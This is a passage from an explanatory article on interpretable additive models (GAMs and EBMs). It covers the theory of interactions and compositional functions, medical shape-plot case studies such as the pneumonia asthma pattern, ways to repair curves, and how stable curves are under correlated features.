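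Parity is an extreme case, and models of ordinary tables seem to be much closer to additive. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) extends the expansion to dependent features and applies it to four kinds of fitted model. On every dataset tested, including a table of census incomes, the single-feature and pair terms together reproduced more than 80% of the variance in a model's predictions. This is encouraging for GA2Ms, but the figure measures agreement with another model rather than with the outcomes, and the remaining variance could include interactions among three or more features.

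Using a complex model instead of the GAM and explaining it one feature at a time has the same limit. The popular method SHAP divides each prediction into one contribution per feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that these contributions are adequate for a whole class of models only if no model in the class has interactions. If a model has interactions, SHAP hides them inside the single-feature contributions.

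### Why one pixel says so little

Besides its 11 billion pairs of inputs, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 568 trillion triples. One second of speech, at 16,000 samples a second, has 128 million pairs. A program doesn't have to consider every pair, though. If it compares only pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, within each colour, about 300,000 pairs remain in the photograph. A computer can handle that many, although reading the heat maps would still be a burden for a person. What the terms would have to express is a bigger problem than their number.

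Objects move around in the frame. Take a strip of four pixels and suppose the task is to detect a dash, meaning two lit pixels side by side with the others dark. The dash can be at the left (pixels 1 and 2) or at the right (3 and 4). The strips with pixels 1 and 3 lit, or 2 and 4, contain no dash. Across the two strips with a dash, every pixel is lit once and dark once, and the same is true of the two strips without one. The totals of any additive model therefore satisfy

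$$S_{12} + S_{34} = S_{13} + S_{24}$$

and the argument about the hallway lamp applies again. No GAM can classify all four strips correctly. Pair terms for neighbouring pixels solve this toy problem, but recognising an ear or a wheel depends on the arrangement of many pixels, and it can appear almost anywhere.

Suppose a collection of photographs shows every object equally often in every position, with anything that leaves the frame on one side coming back on the other. Shifting all the curves of a pixel GAM by one pixel then leaves its accuracy unchanged. Averaging the models for all possible shifts gives another GAM, whose error is no larger than the original's when measured by squared error or the usual log loss. In this averaged model, all pixels share the same curve for each colour, so the prediction depends only on how many pixels have each brightness, and shuffling the pixels at random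 would not change it.

Real photographs aren't this uniform. The sky is usually at the top and the subject in the middle, so a GAM of raw pixels can learn something from position as well as from colour. Only measuring its accuracy can show how much it loses in practice.

Sound has a second symmetry. Reversing the sign of a waveform, as swapping the two wires of a loudspeaker does, leaves the words unchanged. If a dataset contains recordings of both polarities in equal numbers, then by the averaging argument every curve is symmetric around zero, so a sample's contribution depends only on its size. If words can also start at any moment, all samples have the same curve. The best additive model would then give the same prediction for a recording whether it is played forwards or backwards.

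### Functions built from small parts

A table for the parity of 20 switches has more than a million entries, but 19 exclusive-ors, each with only two inputs, are enough to compute it. The first combines two switches, and each later one combines the previous result with the next switch. So few steps are enough because later steps can use earlier results as inputs. A GAM can't do this, since it adds every term directly to the total.

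Deep networks do compute intermediate results, layer by layer. Poggio and colleagues study functions that have the same structure, such as this one with eight inputs:

$$f = h_7\Big(h_5\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),\, h_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\; h_6\big(h_3(x_5,x_6),\, h_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big)$$

They compare a *shallow* network, which has one layer of units between input and output, with a deep network whose connections follow the structure of the function. To guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ for smooth functions of $d$ inputs, the number of units has to grow like

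$$\epsilon^{-d/s} \ \text{(shallow)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (d-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/s} \ \text{(deep)}$$

With $s = 2$ and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 units against 70 for eight inputs, and $10^{32}$ against 630 for 64 inputs. In the proof, a separate small group of units approximates each two-input part. The parts are smooth, so a small error in one causes only a proportionate error in the next.

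The figure for shallow networks applies to the hardest smooth functions, and a particular function can be much easier. Parity depends only on how many switches are up, and a single layer of about $N$ rectified linear units (the standard unit, which outputs zero for negative input and otherwise leaves its input unchanged) can compute the zigzag function that turns this count into the answer. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) describes such one-layer networks as perhaps the simplest that can express parity. Poggio and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that parity takes exponentially fewer units in a deep network. They also point out that depth brings no exponential saving for addition. If the truth is a plain sum of curves, a deep network can't exploit any structure that a GAM doesn't already use.

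These results are about size. For the amount of data, Danhofer and colleagues cite a theorem that Benedikt Bauer and Michael Kohler published in 2019, according to which deep networks can learn at a rate that depends on how many variables interact within each part, and not on the total number of inputs. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proves a similar result for the rectified linear units in common use. If each part of the function has at most $t$ inputs and is at least once differentiable with smoothness $s$, then up to logarithmic factors the squared error falls like

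$$n^{-2s/(2s+t)}$$

This is Stone's formula with $t$ in place of $d$. For rougher parts, the smoothness in the formula shrinks as the parts feed into each other. When all parts have two inputs and $s = 2$, halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data, whether the function has eight inputs or 150,528. This matches the rule-of-thumb rate for a sum of pair terms, but the class of functions is far larger. Additive models, with or without a link function, are special cases in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem. Their curves have one input each, and although the sum has many, it is so smooth that it doesn't slow learning.

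Not every flexible method benefits from additive structure. Schmidt-Hieber shows that estimators built from wavelets, a standard family of localised wave-shaped functions, can converge no faster than the slow general rate even for a function as simple as $h(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$.

The theorem has the same gap as Stone's, because its constants depend on the number of inputs and on how many levels of parts there are. It also assumes that the network has a suitable number of non-zero weights and that training comes close to the smallest possible error on the data. Schmidt-Hieber doesn't analyse whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, comes that close to the smallest error.

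### Do images and speech have small parts?

Poggio and colleagues use "compositional" to describe the function someone wants to compute from an image, which has to consist of small parts. Two tasks on the same image can differ in whether their functions have this structure. They therefore reject calling the image itself compositional because it contains objects with parts and edges. They admit that it isn't clear why practical problems should involve compositional functions. They find the arguments from physics unsatisfactory and conjecture instead that the brain's wiring shapes the questions people ask about images. Schmidt-Hieber says only that it is "conceivable" that many problems where networks do well have such a structure.

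Danhofer and colleagues make a much more general argument. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input's length) consists of a manageable number of parts with only a few inputs each. The proof turns the computation into a circuit of logic gates. For example, if an efficient program can recognise a cat, then cat recognition has this structure.

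The theorem covers almost everything. Parity has the same structure, and so does decrypting a message with the key, so having small parts cannot by itself explain why networks learn to recognise cats. A circuit may also need very many levels of gates, and Schmidt-Hieber's constants depend on the number of levels.

An experiment by Poggio and colleagues gives more specific evidence about images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Two of the networks had four layers in which each unit received input only from a 3-by-3 patch of the layer below, followed by a fifth layer that used the whole fourth layer to choose the class. One was an ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, and the other had separate weights for each position. Both did much better than networks of two and five layers in which every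 unit received input from the whole layer below. Depth was therefore not enough without local connections, and sharing weights was not the main source of the advantage. One would expect these results if recognising the pictures breaks down into local steps. But the experiment used only one small dataset and did not include an additive model.

One rival explanation is that realistic photographs may occupy only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, so the number of dimensions that matter would be much smaller than 150,528. Danhofer and colleagues object that real data often depart from the well-behaved surfaces in the theory, but they add that both explanations may be necessary.

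### Whether training finds the parts

Even if a small network can do a task, a program may not be able to find that network from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography, then no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from inputs and outputs alone. So any proof that an algorithm can learn a function efficiently has to assume more than that the function is built from small parts.

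Small changes in setup can determine whether a network learns parity. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of a fixed number of switches among many, but fail when the number of switches that matter and the number that don't both grow. For the parity of all the switches, the outcome depends on the random starting weights, even when the function and the data stay the same. The network learns efficiently if these weights take only two opposite values, but adding enough random noise to them prevents it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* adds that a sufficiently contrived network can learn any parity, so a claim that a particular function is hard to learn always refers to a particular kind of network and training.

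Some cases are more favourable. Gradient descent can efficiently learn some *staircase functions*, whose terms build step by step from simple ones to larger ones that contain them, because learning each term helps the network find the next. Danhofer and colleagues also show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are separate training data for each of its parts. Collections of labelled photographs rarely provide such data. A convolutional network's design gives it weaker help by restricting each unit to a small patch of its input.

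The newest results bring the theory closer to the networks people use. Earlier guarantees required fewer weights in use than training examples, whereas large modern networks have far more. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) limits the overall magnitude of the weights instead. This magnitude is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer (with a small adjustment for constants), multiplied across layers. Under this limit a network can be as wide as one likes, and the data it needs still grow exponentially only with the number of inputs to each part, not with the total number of inputs. The paper uses this measure because of earlier evidence that gradient-based training tends towards solutions with small weights. The guarantee is for networks that satisfy the limit, so it does not prove that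 training discovers the parts.

Tomaso Poggio is a co-author of this paper, of *Position* and of the 2016 review, so the three are less independent than their dates suggest. *Position* notes some evidence that gradient descent can identify which inputs matter, but acknowledges that whether it can also recover the intermediate functions is an open question. One function can often be broken into small parts in many different ways, so even a network that found such parts might not find ones that a person would recognise.

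## Case reports: what medical shape plots revealed

Researchers found the best-known misleading pattern in a medical model in the mid-1990s, before anybody built GAMs from small trees. A project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and safer. Neural networks were the most accurate method.

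Another method in the comparison produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed this rule to the project's doctors. They considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and go to hospital sooner, and doctors often send them straight to intensive care. This explanation is an informed judgment, and Caruana gives no figures on how the hospitals treated asthmatics.

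Caruana and colleagues list three ways the team could have corrected the networks for asthma: leaving asthmatics out of the training data, dropping the asthma feature, or relabelling all asthmatics as deaths. The team still rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive care, and a network could then recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, a linear model on the log-odds scale. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that could be set to zero or made positive.

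### The same problem twenty years later

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The 46 features come from the patients' histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods in the paper.

The model's asthma plot again showed lower risk. Its plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, two patterns that researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care, and they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this.

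Ten years later, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) put numbers on much the same suspicion. It reports that chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. It also reports that the estimates hardly depend on the type of model, so the pattern is probably not an artefact of the trees. But this is not a replication in new patients, because the data date from 1989, the same year Caruana gives for the pneumonia model's data in his slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

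The age curve in the 2015 model is more intricate. Its score is −0.27 up to the age of 50, reaches zero at about 70, and climbs to +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old therefore has about 1.9 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical patient under 50. Three details stand out:

- The risk jumps at 67. The error bars are fairly narrow there, so Caruana and colleagues think the jump may be real. Many people retire at around 65, which may change their activity, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor.
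- It jumps again at 86. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but the error bars are wider and the jump could be an artefact.
- It drops after 100. There are very few patients over 95, so the likeliest reason is mild *overfitting*, which means that the model has learned accidents of its training data. Caruana and colleagues also mention that people who live this long may be unusually resilient.

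They give five possible explanations for such details: overfitting, correlation with other variables, interaction with other variables, correlation or interaction with unmeasured variables, and a real phenomenon such as retirement. They warn that the models are "still based on correlation" and that it is not yet clear which explanation applies to which detail. The last two explanations overlap, since retirement is itself an unmeasured variable. Even if the jump at 67 is real, it need not be an effect of age itself.

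Caruana and colleagues suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. This would help rule out overfitting but not the other four explanations, because data from new patients at the same hospitals would contain the same correlations.

### Values that nobody measured

Some odd curves reflect how the data were recorded. In the pneumonia data, a zero for heart rate or blood urea nitrogen means nobody measured it or somebody assumed it was normal. The curve for blood urea nitrogen shows reduced risk at zero, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

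*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines an EBM for which 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, meaning that none was entered. No patient has a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125, so the software fills the gap using the abnormal rates on either side. The resulting curve adds 0.22 to the log odds of death throughout the normal range, while a zero contributes −0.04. A patient with a recorded healthy pulse of 70 therefore has predicted odds of death 30% higher than if no pulse had been entered.

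Test accuracy cannot reveal this error, because the test data have the same gap. The error would become dangerous in a hospital that records every pulse. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier users of the data had not noticed it. Anyone who sees the flat stretch on the plot can confirm the cause by looking at the data.

Another case comes from MIMIC-II, a public dataset of intensive-care patients. The *P/F ratio* measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and a higher ratio is better. The risk curve falls as the ratio rises, but it also has a deep, narrow dip at about 323. The ratio was missing for 60% of patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average of the others, 323.6. Doctors often skip the measurement when a quick fingertip check suggests that a patient's oxygen is fine. Most patients recorded at 323 are therefore fairly healthy, so the model predicts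 far too low a risk for the few whose ratio really is 323.

Chen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for spikes at a feature's average, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II. Two popular and more sophisticated ways of filling gaps, which estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements, made the problem worse. They filled in P/F ratios that Chen and colleagues consider too low for patients whom doctors had assumed to be normal. These values lower the predicted risk of truly sick patients over a wide range of the curve, without a conspicuous dip to alert the reader.

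### Marks of treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. Lengerich and colleagues argue that this habit shows up in shape plots. In an invented example, an untreated patient's risk of death in per cent equals her value on some blood test, and treatment gives everybody a risk of 20%, so it is worthwhile for values above 20. If doctors treat everybody from 30 upwards, the observed risk climbs to 30% and then falls abruptly to 20%. If they start at 10, it jumps from 10% to 20%. When doctors start late and follow the threshold only loosely, the risk falls more gradually and the plot shows a hump. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and adherence and found similar jumps and reversals.

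They also automated the search. For each jump in a curve, their program compares how well the jump fits the data with how well a sloping line would. It finds reversals by looking for points where the slope changes sign.

In the pneumonia data, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen rises steeply between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stays level up to 80. Creatinine, like urea, accumulates in the blood when the kidneys fail, yet values above 5 mg/dL are associated with lower mortality. Risk jumps upwards as systolic blood pressure falls below 80 mmHg. Lengerich and colleagues take this jump as a sign that doctors follow a treatment threshold. But in their own scheme, an upward jump where treatment begins means that treatment begins too early, which would be a strange conclusion about dangerously low blood pressure. Something else may change at that level, but the plot does not show what.

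The paper then compares three versions of MIMIC, all from one hospital system. In the later versions, the steep rise in risk for blood urea nitrogen flattened, as did the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60, although one at 80 remained. Other patterns persisted or grew. In all three versions, patients with more than 155 mEq/L of sodium in their blood have a lower risk than patients with 145, the upper end of the healthy range. In the newest version, risk peaks at a creatinine level of about 3.5 mg/dL and then falls sharply.

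MIMIC-IV, the newest version, also contains treatment records. Patients receive more water and electrolytes where the sodium curve turns down, at about 150. More patients receive continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, where the creatinine curve turns down. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from this therapy too.

The treatment records make their explanation more credible than the one for asthma, which rests on what doctors thought likely. But the records show only that treatment changes at the readings where the curve turns, and the patients with the highest readings are not necessarily the sickest. People with long-standing kidney failure, for example, can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill. These patients would lower the right-hand end of the curve even if dialysis saved nobody in intensive care.

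### How often a suspicion proves right

The first explanation for an unexpected curve can be wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes an EBM for detecting overshooting tops in satellite images. Overshooting tops are domes of cloud that rise above the flat top of a strong thunderstorm. The model's brightness curve had an unexpected spike at low values, which the researchers first attributed to shadows. When they marked the pixels with these values on an image, they found that the spike had a different cause. They then edited the curve.

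In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to imitate a neural network that controls an offshore wind farm. The controller lowers output when the grid has too much power and the price is negative. They expected larger cuts at more negative prices, but the curve had an extra dip between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour. In the data, price estimates in this range were more likely than neighbouring estimates to end in a negative final price, so cutting output there makes sense. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that other companies' controllers may not react until the price falls further, but this explanation is still a guess.

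Nobody can calculate a success rate from such reports, because researchers tend to publish their most striking curves and none of these papers resolves every suspicious detail. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong" for its intended use. He was speaking from long experience and did not cite a count.

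The reports show that plots can raise questions that researchers would miss if they looked only at accuracy figures. The chest pain pattern was in the pneumonia data for about 25 years before researchers noticed it in a plot. Some of these questions are harder to answer than others. Researchers can confirm a coding error by looking at the data, but to confirm a treatment effect they need comparable patients who did not get the treatment.

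### Repairing a curve

Experts can change one term of an additive model without retraining the rest. The simplest repair is to delete the term, but as in the earlier hypothetical hospital, deleting the asthma term makes the model treat patients at higher risk as if their risk were average.

Another repair is to enforce *monotonicity*, so that a curve can only rise or only fall. In his slides, Caruana recommends this for the drop in risk after age 100. He mentions an algorithm that does it after training by merging neighbouring values that break the order and replacing them with their weighted average. If 90 patients just under 100 have a score of +0.36 and 10 patients over 100 have +0.26, all of them get +0.35. This works well if the drop is due to overfitting. For asthma, it has the same effect as deleting the term, because the curve has only two values and their weighted average in a centred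 curve is zero. This removes the effect in the wrong direction but doesn't estimate the true size of asthma's effect, which the data do not show.

Redrawing a curve by hand can give an effect the right size only if someone knows what that size is. Chen and colleagues replaced the heart-rate curve between 38 and 125 with a flat line close to the score for a zero, because the zeros represent patients whom doctors believed to be normal. The flatness of the line was an assumption, since nobody knows how the true heart rates were distributed. Redrawing cannot fix the curve for the P/F ratio, because healthy patients and patients at real risk share the value 323 and no single score is right for both. The remedy is to give missing values their own code and retrain the model.

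For asthma, Caruana and colleagues propose that experts redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but they do not say by how much. Test data from the same hospitals cannot be used to choose the amount, because asthmatics there died less often and any positive score would make the predictions worse. According to the slides, models are "rewarded with high accuracy" for learning such patterns. The new value must come from another source, such as patients who received different care, a trial, or expert judgment.

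Expert judgment is fallible too. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) compared clinicians' rankings of risk with actual deaths in intensive care, using groups of patients defined by a model's rules. The clinicians appeared to overestimate the danger of old age. Being over 80 did not by itself raise the risk of death in patients whose bodies were otherwise functioning fairly well. But the death rates also reflect treatment, so they aren't a neutral standard. In the same data, 19% of patients on a breathing tube died, compared with 28% of deeply unconscious patients without one. When an expert disagrees with a curve, either may be wrong, or the expert may be judging a different risk from the one the curve shows.

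The most detailed account of redrawing comes from earthquake research. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes an EBM trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict lateral spreading, in which wet ground loses its strength and slides sideways. Shallow groundwater and strong shaking should both make this more likely, but in the model, groundwater less than 0.7 metres down and the strongest shaking each lowered the predicted likelihood.

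The groundwater curve was based on little data. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and the ground had spread at just 2 of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a missing feature, such as soil type, explains why the ground did not spread at the other 19. They chose by hand which parts of the curves to trust and fitted smooth S-shaped curves to those parts. They then replaced the stretches that contradicted physics, along with parts of the related pair terms.

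Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The new model corrected 56 of the old one's errors but made 109 new ones. At one site near a river, where the ground had not moved, a pair term changed from −3.7 to +3.2, which multiplied the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000 and made a correct prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues consider the overall loss acceptable and argue that the old model was right about this site for the wrong physical reason.

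The redrawn curves may be correct, but the test cannot show it. If the old curves were a proxy for Christchurch's soils, they would help predictions there but might mislead elsewhere. Finding out whether the redrawn curves are better would require comparing the two models on another earthquake.

Adding the missing feature is the only repair that lets the data determine the new curve. In Christchurch the obvious candidate is soil type, but the dataset did not include it. For asthma the missing feature would be the type of care, which helps only if the model can also account for how ill patients were when doctors chose that care.

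Bruninx and colleagues repaired their wind-farm model by removing a single-feature curve. In their first model, the wind farm's output in the current quarter-hour affected the next decision even when any surplus or shortfall came from a bad forecast. Experts could not justify this, so they dropped the curve and relied on an existing pair term that also accounts for the forecast error. They also cut the model from 15 terms to 7. In simulations with real Belgian data, the full model reduced the costs of grid imbalance by 89% and the experts' version by 80%. This difference reflects all the changes together, so the effect of removing the curve alone is unknown.

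### Keep the feature, then edit

Caruana advises against dropping the asthma column before training, even though that may look safer than editing its curve afterwards. In his slides, he tells users to keep potentially offending features in, let the model "become as biased as it can be", and then delete or edit terms.

Suppose half of all wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. In the records, asthma lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points, and wheezing makes no further difference. Without an asthma column, an additive model will show wheezing as lowering the risk by 4 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 1.8 points. With the column, the asthma term accounts for the full 4-point difference, and deleting that term after training leaves the wheezing effect at zero.

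Deleting the asthma term removes the whole pattern only if no other term carries part of it. If a column for inhaler prescriptions matched the asthma column exactly, boosting would tend to split a pattern of −0.4 into two terms of about −0.2, and deleting the asthma term would remove only half of it. Pair terms that contain asthma can also keep part of the pattern. The pneumonia model has features for wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of diseases, and Caruana and colleagues do not test whether any of them still carries part of the asthma pattern after the edit.

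Caruana also replies that a model is right or wrong only for a particular use. An insurer setting prices and putting money aside needs to know how many patients will survive under the care they actually get, so it should leave the asthma term as it is. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the edited version.

This reply is convincing for patterns that come from treatment, as long as the treatment does not change, but it does not explain every odd detail in the plots. In his slides, Caruana calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use right after proposing to remove the drop in risk past age 100. If that drop is due to overfitting, as suspected in the 2015 paper, the insurer should remove it too.

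## Simulations and repeated fits: how stable the curves are

Interpreting a curve causally assumes that the data determine the curve. If another algorithm, random seed or sample of patients would have given a different slope, there may be no pattern to explain. Researchers check this by fitting many models to the same data, or by simulating data for which they know the correct curves.

### Equal accuracy, different curves

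Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained GAMs with nine algorithms on ten datasets with 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 features. Four quite different algorithms were almost equally accurate on average, with AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but they often produced different curves.

One dataset covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. A spline model, which draws smooth curves, showed a strong effect of race. A greedy version of the EBM, which updates the most useful feature at each step instead of taking the features in turn, showed almost none. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, and each varied by about 0.015 between repeated runs, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between the plots. Risk also rose steeply with time spent in jail in the spline model, but not at all in FLAM, an algorithm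 biased toward flat stretches with occasional jumps.

Predictions can still be related to race when the plot for race is flat, because a greedy algorithm may express the same pattern through correlated features, such as postcode. It also tends to neglect features that matter only to a few people. On census income data, the greedy EBM's prediction loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. This comparison also matters to people who never chose a greedy algorithm, because the current EBM software mixes some greedy steps into training by default.

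Changing an EBM's settings can have a similar effect. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) used the same census data and searched for settings that kept accuracy high while making the model predict high incomes equally often for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and the AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.928. They conclude that the model now relies less on sex. The sex curve does contribute less, but the data also record whether somebody is a husband or a wife, and the term for that feature could now account for part of the same pattern.

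### Simulations with known curves

Nobody knows the right curve for real data, so Chang and colleagues trained a GAM on real patient data and treated its curves as the truth. They kept the patients' features, generated new outcomes from those curves, and measured how closely each algorithm recovered them. They repeated this for six datasets with five different models as the truth.

Each algorithm did best when the simulated data came from a model of its own kind. Splines recovered smooth curves well and jumpy ones badly, and FLAM did the reverse. Because nobody knows in advance which kind of curve real data will follow, Chang and colleagues scored each algorithm by its worst result across the five generating models, on a scale from 0 for the worst algorithm in the comparison to 100 for the best.

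| Algorithm | Average AUC on real data | Average worst-case score for recovering curves |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.864 | 54 |
| XGBoost (another boosted-tree GAM) | 0.866 | 52 |
| EBM | 0.866 | 38 |
| Splines | 0.865 | 35 |

Models that differ by only 0.002 in AUC can thus have very different curves. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, partly because trees can show sudden changes. In intensive care data, for example, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these values.

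Their own simulation weakens this explanation. When they generated outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the apparent treatment thresholds may therefore come from how trees split the data. Anyone who finds such a threshold could test it the same way, by simulating outcomes from a smooth curve for the same patients and seeing whether the threshold still appears.

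### Near-duplicate features

Correlated features are one reason why equally accurate models can differ so much. Suppose a hospital weighs every patient twice, an hour apart, and the log odds of some complication rise by 0.02 per kilogram. If the readings are identical, these three models make identical predictions:

| | Slope for the first reading | Slope for the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.02 | 0 |
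| Model B | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Model C | +0.10 | −0.08 |

Between 60 and 100 kg, model C's plot for the second reading falls by 3.2, which makes a higher reading look strongly protective against the complication. But its plot for the first reading rises by 4.0, which more than cancels the fall. If the readings differ by half a kilogram, models A and C differ by only 0.04 in log odds, so it would take a great deal of data to tell them apart. An EBM would tend towards model B because of how the algorithm works, which isn't evidence that both readings matter equally.

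*Concurvity* is the general name for this problem. It occurs when a sum of curves of other features can closely reproduce one feature's curve. No two features need to be duplicates. Many medical records contain height, weight and body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height, so that

$$\log(\text{BMI}) - \log(\text{weight}) + 2\log(\text{height}) = 0$$

Anyone can add five times the left-hand side to a model, one piece per curve, and change three plots without changing a single prediction.

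A table of correlations can also fail to reveal concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where $X_1 = Z$ and $X_2 = |Z|$, with $Z$ normally distributed around zero. The features are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve for $X_1$ reproduces $X_2$ exactly. When the outcome was $X_2$, a neural additive model, which represents each curve with a small neural network, used both features. Their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

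Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that discourages correlated contributions:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\text{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\big|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. In the example above, it reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03.

They then trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other. The penalty made both contributions small, and the importance of most features varied less between runs. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, hardly changed. The penalty reduced the average correlation between contributions from about 0.2 to 0.05, but raised the typical prediction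 error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

The penalty makes the plots tidier, but not always more accurate. In a simulation where only one of two features affected the outcome and their correlation was 0.9, the penalised model usually used the right one. When the features were identical, it used either. On the housing data, the penalised models tended to use only one feature of a correlated pair, such as latitude and longitude, and which one depended on the random start. A strong penalty also pushes the model away from the true contributions when these are correlated, as they are if smoking and drinking both raise the risk of a disease and smokers drink more.

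Another approach is to remove features before training. In *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) had 1,590 features for 363,398 patients. Many of the features overlapped, such as the average and the latest value of the same laboratory test. They used a program to select a small set of predictive features, then trained an EBM on them. This makes the plots easier to compare, but the remaining curves include the influence of the removed features, as the wheezing curve did without an asthma column.

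### Trading between curves and heat maps

A GA2M has a further ambiguity, which remains even when the features are independent. Suppose two drugs are harmless on their own but together add 1.0 to the log odds of kidney failure. The obvious model has two flat curves and a heat map with a single non-zero cell. But a program can move part of the heat map into the curves and the intercept. Each column in this table describes a model that gives exactly the same predictions:

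| | Obvious version | Purified, if half of patients take each drug | Purified, if a tenth take each drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Step in each drug's plot | 0 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Heat map: both drugs | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.81 |
| Heat map: one drug | 0 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Heat map: neither drug | 0 | +0.25 | +0.01 |

Somebody who sees only the plots would call each drug harmless in the first version and dangerous in the second. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose always choosing the version whose heat map contains only what single-feature curves cannot express. Their algorithm, *purification*, subtracts each row's average from that row of the heat map and adds it to the row feature's curve. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every average is zero. Finally, it centres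 the curves by moving their averages into the intercept. The predictions stay the same throughout.

A purified curve shows an average over a stated group of patients, so it depends on which group is used. In the table, where patients take the two drugs independently, the step in one drug's plot equals the share of patients who take the other. For a patient who takes neither drug, starting one of them adds nothing to the risk, whatever the height of the step.

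These changes can be large in practice. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This effect, which came from the separate influences of Los Angeles and San Francisco, disappeared after purification. In models of reoffending, the strength of the single-feature effects varied considerably with the population used for averaging. The paper is inconsistent about whether any of these effects also changed sign.

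The problem is smaller in GA2Ms because they learn the single-feature curves first, but it still occurs. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appears in many interactions. According to Van Ness and colleagues, EBM training now includes purification. Purification works only for models made of flat steps, such as trees. For neural networks, *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) instead adds a penalty during training that keeps each heat map nearly uncorrelated with the curves of its two features.

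### What error bars cover

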